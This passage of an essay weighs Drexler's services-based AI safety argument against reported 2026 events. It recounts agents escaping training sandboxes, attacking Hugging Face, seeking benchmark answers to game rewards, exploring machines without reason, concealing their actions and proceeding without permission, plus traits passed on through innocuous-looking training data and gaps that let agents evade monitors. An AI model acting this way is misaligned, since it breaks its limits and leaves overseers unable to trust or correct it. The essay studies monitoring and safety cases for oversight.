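| Access to tools | Lets the model run programs and use the internet | Low |
| Training on long tasks | Makes the model better at persisting and correcting its mistakes | High, but usually already part of the model |

The control loop can be very simple. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, two widely used comparisons of open and closed models test coding with only a command line and a loop that stops after the model has used a fixed number of tokens. Interconnects considers this picture incomplete because developers train their models to work in fuller harnesses such as Claude Code. A better harness can make a large difference, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed, but a builder can download a good one written by someone else.

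Shah considered training on long tasks the most likely missing breakthrough. Laboratories have worked on it because customers want models that can work for hours without help. All those customers share the cost, including anyone who builds an autonomous agent. Customers for AI services, which Drexler thought would make AGI agents unnecessary, therefore pay for most of what such an agent needs.

The cheap parts don't make an agent reliable. If the risk of failure were the same every hour, a model with a 16-hour time horizon, roughly that of Mythos Preview, would complete a 160-hour working month without failing about once in a thousand attempts. This estimate is too pessimistic, because an agent can recover from many mistakes. Still, OpenAI's agents often needed help with tasks of a few hours, so an agent left alone for a month in 2026 would probably have gone badly off course.

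Unfortunately, this weakness doesn't give people the interval that Drexler expected. A research service also becomes more valuable when it can work longer without help, so the same improvement makes both services and agents better. Between 2024 and 2026, METR's time horizon estimates doubled roughly every three months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach 160 hours in about eleven months.

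An AGI agent in Drexler's full sense would cost more to build, because it would also have to modify itself. Retraining a large model takes a lot of chips, although an agent can edit the software around the model much more cheaply. But an agent could do serious harm without modifying itself.

In his 2019 report, Drexler argued that AGI, unlike services, needed conceptual breakthroughs, both to build it and to make it safe. By 2023 he had partly revised this view, writing that in light of language models, general agents "may be more directly accessible than previously thought". He still thought people would probably develop them.

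Drexler also noted that language models have no goals by default but can become systems with goals by playing the part of one. The same model might summarise a contract or propose a plan for conquering the world, depending on the prompt. If so, a builder might not need a separate planner. If he is right, building a general agent no longer depends on a breakthrough, though making it safe may still require one.

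### How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests and cut off a customer who seems to be building something dangerous. It can't do this once it has published the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the open-weight model and nobody can recall the copies.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures were slightly higher than in October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

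Some lags are longer than the average. A summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, dated October 2026, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Results on benchmarks that developers can't see in advance have also suggested that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be the fault of the companies that testers paid to run the open models.

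Open models are also useful for the kind of work an agent does. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. By contrast, they thought no one had used the open model DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025.

The largest open models still need expensive hardware, which a company can rent more easily than a person can buy. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor were a year or less behind the best models. Someone with a good home computer might therefore wait about a year for abilities that a company with rented servers could get in a few months.

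These lags start when a closed model comes out, so the public is further behind the laboratories' unreleased models than the four-month figure suggests.

### How much time would there be to prepare?

A laboratory that had just developed superintelligent services could use them to build an agent the same day. Its customers could try as soon as they had access, though the laboratory might detect and stop some of them. If the lag stayed about the same, anyone with enough computing power could try roughly four to seven months after that. The interval would be longer only if people extended it, for instance by delaying the release of powerful models or keeping their parameters secret.

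Services might design defences very quickly in that time, but people would still have to install them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could exploit this kind of delay in the web browser Firefox, whose developers had published security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Drexler's defences include physical surveillance and security measures, which would surely take much longer to install than a browser update.

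Part of Drexler's argument holds even if there is no quiet interval. Preparation could continue after the first agents appeared. An agent that a small group built from an open model would face defenders with better models and far more chips. Drexler's point about superpowers would then apply, because the agent's abilities would be impressive but not unusual.

This is much less reassuring if the first dangerous agent comes from a leading laboratory. It could then run on the best model available, and perhaps on the chips the defenders were counting on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were mostly copies of an internal OpenAI model.

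## Can people oversee and verify what an automated pipeline produces?

In 2026, people could still stop an automated research pipeline and reject what it produced, but OpenAI lost weeks of training when it stopped one. People could check some results, such as a faster kernel, much more reliably than others, such as a model's honesty.

Drexler expected oversight of research to be less of a burden than this. He writes that the safety requirements for human oversight of basic AI research are "minimal" and need not slow that research.

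### Watching from outside the loop

Drexler was answering a common worry that competing laboratories would remove people from AI research to go faster, and lose the safety those people provided. His reply relies on the distinction between participation, guidance and monitoring. In the invented laboratory, an engineer who has to approve every network design before training starts is participating, and the search stops when she goes home. If she scores the week's best designs on Friday, and the orchestrator uses her scores to divide next week's computing power, she is guiding, and the search continues all weekend. If she watches which machines the search uses and what its networks can do, and can switch it off, she is monitoring.

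Guidance needn't delay the research because, in Drexler's account, it comes as feedback that trains the research services or helps other services allocate resources.

The argument depends heavily on his assumption that basic research affects nobody until someone builds an application with it. Letting research continue while the person watching it decides what to do is harmless if the research can only produce files that she can delete later. But if it can act on other people's computers, it may do damage before she can stop it.

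Drexler doesn't discuss what kinds of misbehaviour monitors should look for. He leaves that to the experience and safety research of the time.

### A training run that reached the internet

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes the company's report.

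The questions seem to have harmed nobody, and OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. Its monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it about three minutes later. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

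OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, set out a rule for such cases. Staff are expected to pause the activity if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert belonged in that category, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows. The software detected the problem quickly and a person soon looked at it, so most of the delay came from deciding what to do.

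This was a training run, which Drexler would class as research. Training looked much safer in 2019, when most of the networks being trained could do little except produce an output. By 2026, laboratories were training models by having them practice long tasks, often with tools and the ability to run code, so an experiment on a training method can include an agent that takes actions.

The September run followed a similar incident in July, when agents taking an internal test attacked Hugging Face. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

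Problems can arise even when a task consists entirely of AI research. OpenAI asked an internal model to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it devised a new schedule for lowering the learning rate. The company also cites this test as an example of how a persistent model can find and exploit weaknesses in its environment. When the model met a restriction, it often looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models had stopped.

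Models are also least prepared to behave well during research. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. A released model has at least been through that training, although Drexler located the main danger in applications.

His assumption is therefore a poor description of AI research in 2026. It could become more accurate if laboratories isolated their research better, as OpenAI has tried to do, but people would have to build, test and repair that isolation.

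### What the pauses cost

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided separately about each type of work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run had to wait until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

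The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company used teams of agents to try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. After fixing these, it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It had already decided to abandon the model involved in the incident, even though the training process had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

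The pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 per cent of a year. This figure overstates the loss in one respect, because neither pause stopped all of OpenAI's research. When the company restricted work on Astra in August, other models used most of the freed computing power. But the figure leaves out the engineers' time and the work that stayed on hold for longer. The same delay would also matter more if research progressed faster. If software efficiency were doubling every month, 25 days would be most of the time needed for a doubling.

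Monitoring takes a lot of computing power even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that its new system needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Simple detectors check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are more thorough but use more computing power. If a laboratory's chips were fully occupied with monitored work and had to run the monitors too, they would do about a sixth less research (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). Drexler counts only the time research spends waiting for people, so his argument leaves out the computing power that monitoring uses.

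He could fairly reply that OpenAI spent much of August building protections it should already have had. Its monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. A better-prepared laboratory might have lost less time. Monitoring is also meant to prompt interventions such as a pause.

That reply is less convincing for September, when an agent got through restrictions that OpenAI had been strengthening for weeks. New models may also keep requiring new protections. Drexler is still right that people needn't approve every research step. But OpenAI's experience fits badly with his stronger claim that laboratories could maximise the rate of progress without sacrificing the human roles that keep research safe.

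### More work than anyone can read

People who guide research have to assess its results. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, reducing one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If careful review took a tenth of that time, one person would need almost five months to review all the fixes.

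Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A laboratory in that position can wait for its reviewers, have them read only a sample of the code, or have software do the review.

Sometimes a person can judge the work without reading it. The engineer could count the errors before and after the 800 fixes, which is an example of guidance in Drexler's sense. But she could not tell from the count whether one of the fixes had opened a security hole.

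People who stop doing the work may also slowly lose the knowledge they need to judge and guide it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single remark about bad days, but it points to a weakness in relying on people to guide the work from outside.

Scores can mislead even a knowledgeable reviewer. OpenAI defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in training without achieving the intended outcome. Before testing its network access, the agent in the September incident guessed that its question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's data. If it had found the answer, it would presumably have scored as well as an agent that had done the research.

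A reviewer could tell the two apart by reading the record of what each agent did, but that takes much longer than reading the score, and a large laboratory produces far too many records for people to read.

### Traits that pass through training data

Some faults would escape even a reviewer who read everything a pipeline produced. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls, then had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training.

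The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers took lists of numbers from a model that earlier training had made malicious, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model they trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 per cent of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. If two networks start with the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's output tends to move its parameters towards the other's, whatever the output is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step.

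This makes inherited traits harder to catch than the preference for long answers in the earlier example, which an engineer could find by counting words. She would find no hint of owls in a list of numbers, so she would have to test the new model itself and think to ask about owls.

Cloud and colleagues deliberately gave their models these traits and trained on very narrow data. The effect could be much weaker in ordinary training, which mixes one model's output with a lot of other data. A laboratory can also reduce the risk by starting each new model from new random weights, or by using data from an unrelated model. The risk is greatest when developers repeatedly refine the same original network on data generated by models derived from it.

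### Twenty generations of checks

Testing the finished model worked in at least one important case. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. In one test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took that opportunity 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

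The planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more capable but did worse on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. OpenAI cancelled the public release, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from being lazy.

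People had therefore assessed a product of the pipeline and rejected it, much as Drexler recommends. The case also shows that good behaviour in one generation may not last into the next. Cancelling a public release does not by itself stop a laboratory from using the model in its own research.

A long series of generations needs very reliable checks. Suppose each of 20 generations contains one harmful change, and the check misses 2 per cent of such changes. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful change gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

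Adding another check helps a great deal if it has different weaknesses:

| Checks on each generation | Changes missed | Chance that at least one gets through in 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One check that misses 2% | 2% | 33% |
| The same, plus a check that catches half of what it misses | 1% | 18% |
| Two independent checks that each miss 2% | 0.04% | 0.8% |

A laboratory with a single check could keep the total risk to 1 per cent only if that check missed no more than about one harmful change in 2,000.

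Assuming one harmful change in every generation may be too pessimistic. If only a tenth of generations contained one, the 33 per cent would fall to about 4 per cent.

The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. If the same kind of fault keeps recurring, the laboratory may catch it every time if its check can detect that kind of fault, but will otherwise miss it every time. The risk will grow with each generation if a missed fault makes a model worse at finding faults and the laboratory uses that model to check its successors.

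### Could AI do the checking?

Drexler expected AI to make oversight easier as well as more necessary. He suggested training models on news, history, law and fiction to predict what people would approve of. Such a model would often be wrong about approval, but he thought it could more reliably predict which matters people would care about. The system could refer a matter to people when the model predicted that they would care about it but couldn't predict whether they would approve, so they would spend their time on the doubtful cases.

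He recognised that a model of approval can be used to judge predicted consequences, but may not cover those that nobody foresaw.

Overseers would also rely on AI for explanations, and how developers reward those explanations affects how honest they are. Suppose a service proposes a training run that would cut costs by 4 per cent. A frank description has a 50 per cent chance of approval, while one that plays down the risks has a 90 per cent chance. If the developers give the service one point of reward for each percentage point saved, the frank description earns an average of 2 points and the misleading one 3.6, so training will favour the misleading one.

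Drexler proposes rewarding advice according to how well it turns out when people follow it. Both descriptions then earn 4, and the service gains nothing by misleading anyone. He warns that competition could still reward systems whose advice is merely appealing. A laboratory might recreate this problem by favouring the service that gets the most proposals approved.

The main advantage of AI reviewers is that a laboratory can add more of them as its output grows. They have also found problems that people missed. In September, agents testing OpenAI's research environments found ways out that its staff had not known about, and the company closed them before resuming training. According to The Tribune, OpenAI reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors detecting it.

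OpenAI also tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be minor. In one missed case, a model explored other machines without a good reason after a resource it expected had disappeared. The result is encouraging, but the test could only include misbehaviour that somebody had already noticed.

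The same difficulty arises in measuring how reliable an AI reviewer is. Engineers could plant known faults in a model or its code and count how many the reviewer finds. If it finds all n planted faults, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of such faults. Showing that it misses less than 2 per cent would therefore take about 150 planted faults, and less than one in 2,000 would take about 6,000. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault that engineers had thought to plant.

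AI could also help by doing research on oversight. In Anthropic's April experiment, agents far outperformed two researchers at finding ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. People will face a similar problem if models become much better than humans at AI research. But the agents could improve their methods quickly because the experiment had correct answers to score them against. There will be no such score if nobody can tell whether a stronger model's work is right.

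Automated alignment research is most convincing when it produces something people can check in another way, such as a monitor they can test on new cases. It is much less convincing when it replaces human judgement about whether the research has succeeded.

People outside the company can examine the checkers too. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

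### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

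A laboratory might make a safety case that a training run will not harm anyone outside the laboratory. It could argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will notice if it does, and that staff will then stop the run in time. Each part of the argument would need its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out.

OpenAI had relied on an argument of this kind before the September incident. According to Business Standard, its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the access. Because the assumptions were written down, the company could see which part of the argument had failed, and this gave it a specific reason to pause its other training.

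The proposal also moves the check earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI wants them for models that are still in training and may never reach a customer. This is a sensible response to its incidents and a fairly direct admission that research can be dangerous before it produces an application.

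OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models may become complex in new ways at each level of capability. A laboratory training its most capable model yet has to base its safety argument partly on the behaviour of weaker models, whereas an aircraft engineer can draw on decades of experience with similar aircraft.

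Someone also has to decide whether the safety case is good enough. If the company that wants to continue the run both writes and approves it, competition could weaken the standard. Outside reviewers would be more independent, but they would need access to confidential evidence and time to study it.

In Drexler's terms, people participate in a run if it can't continue until they accept a document. How much this slows the work depends on how often it happens. A week-long review adds about 8 per cent to a twelve-week training run. If better software cuts the run to one week, the same review doubles the total time, and the laboratory will have a much stronger incentive to shorten the review or hand it to an AI reviewer.
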